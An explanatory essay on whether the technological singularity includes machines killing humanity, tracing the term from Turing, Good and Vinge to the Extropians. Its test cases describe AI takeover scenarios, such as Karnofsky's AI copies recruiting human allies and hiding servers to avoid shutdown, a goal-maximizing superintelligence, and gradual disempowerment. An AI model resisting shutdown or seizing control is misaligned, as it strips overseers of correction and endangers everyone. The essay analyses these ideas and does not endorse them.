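# Does the technological singularity include machines killing humanity?

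## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, in most versions by the creation of minds more intelligent than any human. People who use the term disagree about whether it covers a future in which those minds kill everyone. Some would call that the worst form of the singularity. Others would call it a failure to reach the singularity, because they take the word to mean a future in which people flourish.

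People use the word in both ways. According to Axios' *The singularity is here, again*, some believers expect an extinction event, while others imagine humans merging with machines and becoming immortal. WGBH's *the ethics of the singularity* (2015) speaks of singularity optimists and singularity pessimists, who both use the word for the arrival of machines far smarter than people. In Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, the singularity is a revolt in which people make smart robots and treat them badly, and the robots "rebel and slaughter humanity". The columnist had come to doubt that this would happen. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that poverty, disease and want will disappear and machines will satisfy every human desire at once. Someone who learned the word from the robot revolt and someone who learned it from Kurzweil could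 argue about the singularity without realizing that they meant different things.

### Three questions in one sentence

"Does the singularity include machines killing humanity?" combines three questions. The verbal question is whether the word "singularity" covers such a case. The factual question is whether machines smarter than people would probably kill humanity. The evaluative question is whether that would be bad.

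Two hypothetical people, Ruth and Tom, both expect that a machine much smarter than people would kill everyone, and both find the prospect horrifying. Ruth says that the singularity will kill us, while Tom says that we will die before we reach it. They would vote for the same laws and disagree only about what "singularity" means. Ines uses the word as Ruth does and shares her horror, but she thinks that a very smart machine would most likely leave people alone. She and Ruth disagree about what would happen, and defining the word can't settle that. Hugo accepts Ruth's use of the word and her prediction, but he regards the machines as humanity's rightful heirs and would not mourn the species. He welcomes this replacement, which is called succession, so he and Ruth disagree about value.

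Philosophers call a disagreement like Ruth and Tom's a verbal dispute, because if the two agreed on what "singularity" meant, they would agree on whether the sentence was true. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for isolating such disputes in *Verbal Disputes*, which is mainly to ban the contested word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about. Without the word "singularity", Ruth and Tom have nothing left to disagree about, but Ruth and Ines can still disagree about whether a machine far smarter than us would probably kill everyone.

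The verbal question matters because confusing it with the other two can lead people to unsupported conclusions. Suppose somebody argues from the growth of computing power that the singularity is coming, and also defines the singularity as a time of plenty. They may conclude that plenty is coming, but the evidence about computers bears only on how capable machines will become, and the plenty comes only from the definition. Someone else who takes the word to mean a robot revolt, and finds robot revolts silly, may decide that machines smarter than people are not worth thinking about.

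### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, though definitions differ on how far. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The essay *The Problem* requires only that an AI substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. A machine could outperform every living scientist and general and still not meet Chalmers's definition.

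An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems design more intelligent systems, faster and faster. Chalmers takes the reasoning from the statistician I. J. Good. A machine more intelligent than people would be better than people at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, then the first machine could design something more intelligent than itself, and its successor could repeat the step. Chalmers turns this into an argument with three premises:

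1. There will be AI before long.
2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", his word for anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to stop the research could be one. He also assumes that we can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, though he grants that a critic might deny this. The conclusion is that there will be superintelligence, and the argument includes no claim about whether anyone will be alive to see it.

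Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines get faster without necessarily getting cleverer. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years. Infinitely many doublings are physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks that machines might still far exceed human capacity in a fairly short time, since human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits.

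A "hard takeoff" is a quick, sudden transition to superintelligence. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, rightly distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. A self-improvement loop could start slowly, and human engineers could produce a sudden leap without one. Doubting a hard takeoff is therefore not a reason to doubt the loop or the danger of the machines it might produce.

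### Takeover, catastrophe and transhumanism

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses "defeat" for an outcome in which people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Two of those three fates leave people alive, so a takeover is not the same as extinction, though it might lead to it.

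An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that permanent disempowerment, in which people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, would be an existential catastrophe. In the mildest version it describes, people stay prosperous and daily life gets no worse than today, but the economy has stopped serving human ends and nobody can reverse this. The paper still counts this as an enormous loss of human potential.

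Risk estimates do not always refer to the same outcome. *The Problem* quotes the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" in the next 20 years at 10%, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50%. The two figures may be consistent, since the larger one has no deadline and does not mention extinction, or Hinton may have been speaking loosely.

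Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Posthumans are the beings that could eventually result, descended from humans or made by them, with abilities far greater than human ones. A transhumanist can welcome a future with no *Homo sapiens*, provided that people changed themselves by choice. So "humanity survives" can mean narrowly that the biological species continues, or broadly that its descendants do.

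### Definitions with and without an outcome

An outcome-neutral definition of the singularity describes an event without specifying whether humans survive it. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), who does not accept the singularity hypothesis, describes the singularity as a discontinuity in history after which our fate, good or bad, depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term for a supposed threshold in AI development, also without specifying an outcome. He reserves "social singularity" for the upheaval that people might cause merely by expecting that threshold.

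In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the futurist David Wood defines the singularity as a radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that takes perhaps a decade at most and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition leaves open whether humanity survives, but it also makes a claim about the limits of forecasting. Wood compares the situation to a nuclear bomb on a random trigger, which will certainly be devastating but could go off at any time. The analogy supports his call for urgency, but it gives less support to his claim that the outcome is unforeseeable, because the bomb's effect is predictable.

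An outcome-laden definition of the singularity includes a good or bad result for humans. Wood observes that some people who speak of the Singularity seem to presuppose a glorious ending. A definition that equates it with a robot massacre also includes an outcome. Under a neutral definition, "the singularity will kill everyone" is a prediction, and evidence can count for or against it. The sentence contradicts itself if "singularity" already means human flourishing, and it is true by definition, and therefore uninformative, if the word already means the massacre.

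Both the philosopher Chalmers and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge use "singularity" neutrally, treating human extinction as one possible outcome. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible dangers of a singularity and a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits. Vinge, whose 1993 essay made the term popular, named the "physical extinction of the human race" as a possibility, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

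### Six test cases

Definitions that sound alike can classify the same future differently. The six futures below differ in how intelligent the machines are, whether people die, and what kills them. The details of each are stipulated, because an unlikely case can test a definition as well as a likely one.

In case 1, machines no smarter than people win a war against humanity and kill everyone. Karnofsky argues that they wouldn't need superior intelligence to win. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computers used to create it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, even before the copies earned money and bought more hardware. To the objection that people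 could try to switch off the servers, he replies that the machines might recruit human allies and hide on property of their own. He sets aside why they would attack. Such a population might also do research and improve itself, so case 1 has to include the assumption that no machine ever becomes smarter than people.

In Case 2, a superintelligence kills humanity as a by-product of pursuing its goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* updates the name and describes a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. Its designers are competent, and nobody involved is malicious. The machine kills people without hating them, because it can use the matter and energy they depend on and its goal gives it no reason to spare them.

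In case 3, humans gradually hand over control and die out without a war. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without any sudden jump in what AI can do. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that let AI decide, and wages disappear. States come to depend on taxes from AI profits and have little reason to listen to their citizens. Growing economic power then brings influence over politics and culture, which makes the process harder to reverse. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford the necessities of life. Jedlička objects that the scenario shows society sliding into catastrophe with hardly any opposition, when history would lead us to expect conflict. That is a serious objection to the forecast, but the case can still be used to test what a word means.

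In case 4, biological humans disappear by merging with machines or by uploading, which means transferring the workings of a brain to a computer. Everyone does it willingly, and the resulting posthumans lead good lives. Whether anyone has died is much harder to say. Chalmers asks whether an uploaded human would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as before. If the answer to both is yes, everyone has survived, but if uploading fails to preserve the person, everyone has died and been replaced by copies.

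In case 5, people use AI to design a weapon, such as an engineered virus, and destroy humanity with it before any superintelligence exists. The AI is a tool and has no plans of its own. Kulveit and colleagues list this kind of deliberate misuse, with novel bioweapons as an example, separately from the danger of AI systems that act on their own against human interests.

In case 6, a superintelligence exists and humans thrive. They remain biological, nobody rules them against their will, and disease and poverty are gone. The machine may be as intelligent as the squiggle maximizer and may have come from the same feedback loop, but its goals are good for people. The older term for such a machine is "Friendly AI", and researchers now usually call it "aligned AI".

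## 1951 to 1993: Turing, Good and Vinge on machines that surpass humans

Most of the founding texts on the singularity predict that machines will surpass people, and none guarantees that people will survive. The writers named several possible outcomes, and the statistician I. J. Good reversed his view of which to expect.

### Turing and von Neumann

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told a BBC radio audience to expect machines to take control. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012). The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Turing compared the result to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which a writer warns that machines will evolve beyond their makers.

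Turing predicted something like a takeover by machines, but he did not say what they would do once in control or whether people would survive. He expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and he did not mention anyone dying.

The word "singularity" first appears in this history in 1958, in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the remark but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds.

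Ulam was paraphrasing a conversation in a single sentence, so the remark can't support much interpretation. It does not imply extinction. The spread of farming, for example, ended human affairs as hunter-gatherers had known them, but the human population grew.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, and the two talked about intelligent machines over games of chess. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) is one of the earliest accounts of the intelligence explosion. Good predicted an "explosion" once people had built a machine good enough to design a better one. People would then hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the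 problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained how engineers might get that far. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. Good inferred that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times as much as the lizard machine, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

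Good also thought that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, but that people could get around this by letting it improve itself. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The problems he foresaw for people were overpopulation, once the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment. He thought that properly "motivated" machines could suggest remedies for both.

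Three years later, Good (1965) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine would start the feedback loop that Chalmers later took from Good, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

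"Unquestionably" is too strong. A machine could be better than any person at designing machines and still be unable to design one better than itself, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. To deal with this, Chalmers's later version of the argument allows for defeaters and assumes that each generation can improve on the one before. Good had allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it unlikely. In 1965 he added that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, spending twice as much would probably buy ultraintelligence.

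The filmmaker James Barrat observes that people who quote Good's argument usually leave out the proviso about docility. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat takes the proviso to show that Good thought the machine would have to tell people how to control it. As a safety plan this is nearly circular, because people could rely on the machine's instructions only if it were already inclined to help them.

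Good nevertheless began the 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat thinks Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and believed only better thinking could save people from them. Good himself wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with problems "created by microbes and men". On this view, people risk extinction whether or not they build the machine, and building it soon is safer.

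By 1998 Good had reversed this view. The IEEE Computer Society gave him an award that year and asked him for a biography, which he wrote but never read aloud. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In it Good says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition will keep people from stopping the machines from taking over. He adds that people are lemmings. The note is short and gives only this one reason for his suspicion. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine fits both his earlier belief that it would save humanity and his later suspicion that it would destroy humanity.

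Good never used the word "singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*. He compared the change to the center of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into.

### A singularity in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example because its value grows without limit. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dx/dt = x², and x = 1 when t = 0, then x = 1/(1 − t). This solves the equation because its derivative, 1/(1 − t)², equals x². As t approaches 1 from below, the denominator shrinks to zero and x grows without limit.

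Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. If x grows at a rate equal to x, so that dx/dt = x, the solution is x = eᵗ, which is enormous for large t but always finite. The table shows both quantities from the same starting value.

| Time t | Growth at rate x²: x = 1/(1 − t) | Exponential growth: x = eᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.46 |
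| 0.99 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.72 |

An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double, but a quantity x that grows at the rate x² doubles faster each time. Its first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. Chalmers's speed explosion has the same pattern.

In November 1960 *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, a paper on human population growth by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), they used 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. They argued that people are unusual among animals because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards,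 and each person's contribution to growth would rise with the number of people. If the growth rate per person is proportional to the population N, the total growth rate is proportional to N².

This is the worked example again with different constants. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes the model as dN/dt = a₀N¹⁺ᵏ, where a₀ is a constant, and gives the best-fitting value of k as approximately 1. The formula that the three researchers obtained for the population in year t was

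N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The stated margin of error is five and a half years in either direction, so the data could not single out Friday the thirteenth as the date.

The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for the start of 1960 and more than 470 billion for the middle of 2026. The actual number in mid-2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), or 8.2 billion, according to the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). According to the formula, the population would have passed 8.3 billion in 2004.

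Von Foerster's model fit world population for about three decades. Willms finds that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, roughly halfway to doomsday, while IBTimes UK reports that it began to fall behind around 1993. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. When the predicted day arrived, UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported that the forecast had failed, but described the model as exponential, and an exponential model would not have produced a doomsday date.

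TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that von Foerster wanted to show that a population growing at an accelerating rate is headed for trouble even if technology supplies unlimited food. He did not expect an infinite number of people. He said people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population at a desired level, perhaps by heavily taxing families with more than two children.

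Von Foerster's formula gives a population that becomes infinite on a certain date. The number of people can't be infinite, so the formula has to stop being true before then. The formula doesn't predict deaths, so von Foerster had to add the claim about crowding to turn the singularity into a doomsday. A similar curve fitted to the growth of machine intelligence also could not show, by itself, whether people would survive.

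### Vinge's 1993 essay

Vinge gave the idea its fullest early statement at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He described four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
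- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the awakened computer is an artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. In the other cases, people are part of the superhuman mind or become superhuman themselves. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought it would very likely be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because engineers could build on humans, in whom evolution had already solved the hardest problems. A definition that allows all four routes can't require a war between people and machines, since some routes might not produce separate machines to fight.

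Vinge bases his argument for rapid change on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the consequences of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would have a similar advantage over humans, and could use it to create still more intelligent minds in still less time. Vinge calls this an "exponential runaway". By "singularity" he meant a point at which "our old models must be discarded", as the population formula had to be. He did not need any quantity to become infinite, so his argument is unaffected by the fact, shown above, that exponential growth has no mathematical singularity.

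Vinge thought that science fiction writers were among the first to notice the problem. When they tried to write specific stories about what technology might do, they increasingly found an "opaque wall" across the future. When asked what would happen a month or two after the Singularity, Vinge himself could offer only analogies. His emphasis on what people cannot foresee goes beyond Good's feedback loop, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later classified the two ideas separately.

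Vinge said that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Good's guess of 1978 was one of the predictions that had failed. Vinge also predicted in the same passage that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023, so the range ending in 2030 gave him some extra room. His evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain, and most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with him. Vinge expected the software to take longer, with many false starts.

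Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. Some critics denied that machines could think, and a minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons did far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 might have been too weak by a factor of ten billion. Computers would still become very powerful, but progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of better ones. He thought people would probably regard the result as a golden age.

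That passage counts against equating the singularity with a time of plenty, because Vinge describes a golden age that would follow if the Singularity never came. Elsewhere in the essay he calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and says that without it there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

If the Singularity was possible, though, Vinge thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else made those advances first. Good gave much the same reason for his pessimism in 1998. Vinge thought people could still influence how the process began. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push might change the result but nobody can be sure which push is right.

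### Extinction and the other outcomes

Vinge distinguished two degrees of superhuman intelligence. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human mind but much faster, while "strong superhumanity" involves a difference in kind. He found this difference hard to describe, but illustrated it with a dog's mind running at very high speed, which might live through a thousand years of a dog's experience without reaching a single human insight. He thought that many people who speculated about superintelligence were imagining only the weak form, and that thinking about the strong form was a better guide to life after the Singularity. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind safely confined.

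Vinge criticized Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences of the intelligence explosion. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He thought the posthuman era could be "pretty bad", with the "physical extinction of the human race" as one possibility. He also cited nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's remark that governments with such powerful technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

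Vinge thought that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility, and he asked his readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He wrote that a posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, which could run devices or do routine work inside a much larger mind. Some might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to one task that they would have belonged in a mental hospital in 1993. These minds might not be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

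Biological humans could be extinct in that future too, so Vinge's worse fate may include human extinction. It is worse than extinction alone only if the leftover minds can feel anything, since otherwise it is no worse for them than an empty future. Vinge calls some of them self-aware, which suggests that he thought they could suffer.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer than AI, because people would take part in the change, but he could not convince himself that it was. Amplifying individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, and he thought a creature built from scratch might be kinder.

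The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to become their own successors. The new beings' knowledge of where they came from would temper whatever injustice followed. They would treat people who chose to remain unaltered kindly, and might even let them seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. Immortality would be possible, or at least a life as long as the universe could be made to last.

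Even this troubled him. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. To live forever, it would have to keep growing, and eventually it would become so great that it might have little fellow feeling for the person it had once been. Minds might also copy parts of themselves and merge with one another. Vinge observed that this future fitted many of our happiest dreams but in other ways looked a lot like his worst case. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil.

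Vinge's Singularity is therefore the arrival of superhuman minds. Human extinction or immortality might follow, but neither is part of what he meant by the word.

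## 1988 to 2000: Transhumanists turn the singularity into a hope

Many who adopted Vinge's term "singularity" in the 1990s were transhumanists who hoped to become superhuman themselves, and by 2000 some of them were using it to mean a goal to work toward. They welcomed minds greater than ours mainly because the machines might be our descendants or might be wise enough to do what is right, though neither would guarantee that any humans survive.

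### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted, and welcomed, a "postbiological" world in which machines displace humans. He borrowed part of his argument from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory of the origin of life. Cairns-Smith had proposed that the first things to evolve were clay crystals, that some of them came to use carbon molecules, and that the molecules eventually no longer needed the clay. He called this a genetic takeover. Moravec thought a second one had begun. People inherit both genes and knowledge, and the knowledge grows much faster than genes can change. So far humans have been needed to carry that knowledge on, but he expected this to end once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves.

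Moravec saw these machines as humanity's children because they would inherit its culture. He expected biological people to live off the machines' work for a while and then quietly fade away, as elderly parents do. Anyone who didn't want to be left behind could upload their mind to a computer. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time and replaces each layer with a simulation, once the patient has agreed that nothing feels different. He thought the patient would survive this because a person is the pattern of processes in their brain and body, whatever material those processes run on.

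*Robot* (1999) discusses the people who stay behind in more detail. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot companies would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. This is close to case 3, in which people die out without a war. To prevent it, he proposed taxing and regulating the companies so that they supported everyone in comfort. Vinge, who knew of the scenario before the book came out, summarized it as old-style humans getting the Earth while "hardball competition" rules elsewhere. Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last forever.

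Moravec and Vinge both thought that superhuman machines might end biological humanity, but only Vinge listed this among the bad outcomes. They disagreed about value, as Ruth and Hugo do. Present-day defenders of succession use similar arguments.

The comparison with parents supports Moravec's view less than he needs it to. Parents will die whether or not they have children, but a species has no fixed lifespan, so building the machines might be what ends it. Parents are also glad for their children partly because the children can enjoy their lives. If the machines feel nothing, no one will be left to enjoy what humans pass on.

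Moravec could also be harsh about people who were left behind. *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, reports an exchange between Moravec and the critic Mark Dery about the idea that humans are a failed experiment, and that some human cultures are worse failures than others. When Dery said he would not compare failed strains of reptile to people at the bottom of the economic ladder, Moravec answered, "But I would."

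### The Extropians and the inflection point

Goertzel names Moravec among the well-known people behind the Extropian movement. *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the Extropians as a 1990s online group of libertarian transhumanists who were optimistic about technology. Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson were members. The philosopher Max More helped found the group's magazine, *Extropy*, which had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997. More later wrote, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that most of current transhumanism grew out of the Extropians.

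The group did not agree on what Vinge's word meant. Alexander Chislenko, announcing a new issue of the online magazine in 1998, quoted a description of the Singularity as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview". He asked whether development would reach infinite speed around 2030 or merely become too fast for humans to comprehend.

Some Extropians used a definition that involves neither. They called the singularity an inflection point, the place on an S-shaped curve where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. For example, if x is the fraction of some ultimate level of technology that people have reached, x might grow at the rate x(1 − x). While x is small, 1 − x is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The rate rises from 0.09 at x = 0.1 to its maximum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, which is the inflection point, then falls back to 0.09 at x = 0.9. Nothing becomes infinite at the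 inflection point, unlike in von Foerster's formula for population.

An inflection point need not involve superhuman minds. A human population that grows quickly and then levels off passes through one, and few people would call that a singularity. The definition fits both human survival and extinction, because it describes only the shape of a curve.

### More's surge

In 1998 Hanson tried to get people to examine Vinge's idea more critically. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about it were so wide-ranging that they rarely stayed on one topic for long enough. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Good and Moravec were invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each commentary, and the discussion continued for two weeks on the Extropians' mailing list. Brin, Broderick and colleagues republished eight of the commentaries as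 a book chapter, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013).

More was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically. He pointed out that scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to make themselves smarter. A machine that thought like a person but much faster would still have to wait for the results of its experiments and would still have a limited imagination.

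He was even more doubtful that a superintelligence would transform the world within weeks. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, most of them slower than itself. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much effect on productivity, because firms first had to reorganize their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought superintelligence would most likely come from combining humans with machines, and he looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself.

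Hanson also questioned the feedback loop, because engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but chips had kept improving at much the same rate.

These are good objections to a sudden break, and Vinge had no proof that they were wrong. He hoped for a slow transition, which he said would be much safer, although he thought a very fast one was most likely. But More's surge could still end badly for people, as in case 3, where the machines gradually take over through the same companies and markets that More expected to slow them down.

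### Three claims under one name

Bostrom was then one of the more confident forecasters. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the next century. In his commentary on Vinge, he distinguished three things that people might mean by "the singularity":

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of it is nearly vertical.
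- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates a mind more intelligent than humans.
- **Unpredictability:** nobody can know what happens afterward, except perhaps what follows from the laws of physics.

Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three were part of the definition. Suppose that superintelligence arrives and progress becomes nearly vertical, but people had predicted the results quite well. One could say either that no singularity occurred or that one did and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a "purely verbal" question, but one worth settling so that people wouldn't misunderstand one another. Vinge answered that near-vertical progress was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

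None of Bostrom's three claims includes human survival or human extinction. If a superintelligence killed everyone tomorrow, all three could still be true.

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. If nobody can know anything about life after it, nobody can know which actions now would make it go better, and there is no reason to try. He also thought some predictions were fairly safe. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several were competing, people might be able to use economics to predict some of their behavior.

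Bostrom thought the best guide to what a superintelligence would do would be the values of the people who built it. It would have the power to arrange matter as it wanted, so the outcome would depend on what it wanted. Unless its builders made a serious mistake, it would want what they wanted. Bostrom therefore suggested that the future might run along one of a small number of "tracks", each ending in a world that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values.

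He denied that a sufficiently intelligent machine would rebel against its original purpose and choose a worthier one. He gave the example of a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He saw nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

The park benches are an early version of the paperclip-shaped squiggles in case 2. Bostrom did not mention what would happen to people, but the matter in their bodies could also be made into benches. He evidently thought the example unlikely, because somebody would have to choose benches or make a serious mistake. That is reassuring only if such mistakes are easy to avoid, and he did not argue that they are.

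### Horizons and the Transcension

In his own commentary, the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported a different list by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg, who distinguished three versions of the singularity. In the *Transcension*, people become something completely different and unknowable by augmenting themselves or uploading. The *Inflexion Point* is where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to flatten. The *Wall*, or *Prediction Horizon*, is the date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

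Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it is the most overwhelming. He said that people end discussions by saying that nobody can predict life after the singularity, much as believers end them by appealing to the will of God. They can also come to see the event as destiny and feel helpless. By "dangerous" he meant the idea's effect on people's thinking, not the danger of being killed. That effect could still matter for survival, since people who believe they are destined to become something greater have less reason to check whether the machines will prevent it.

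Sandberg's definition of Transcension requires that we become more than human. If machines killed everyone and nobody was augmented or uploaded, there would be no Transcension, though there could still be a Prediction Horizon for anyone looking ahead from 1998. His list also includes two definitions that don't specify what happens to humans. Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, proposed replacing "singularity" with "the transcendence" or "the transcension", because its mathematical associations encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Either new name would also have seemed to rule out machines killing humanity. Vinge liked "the transcendence" and agreed that it avoided suggesting that something becomes infinite, but he worried about its religious associations.

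Vinge accepted the Prediction Horizon as part of what he meant by the singularity, but several commentators thought he had exaggerated it. He had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly, and that since people can, a much more capable mind might still be able to explain itself to them.

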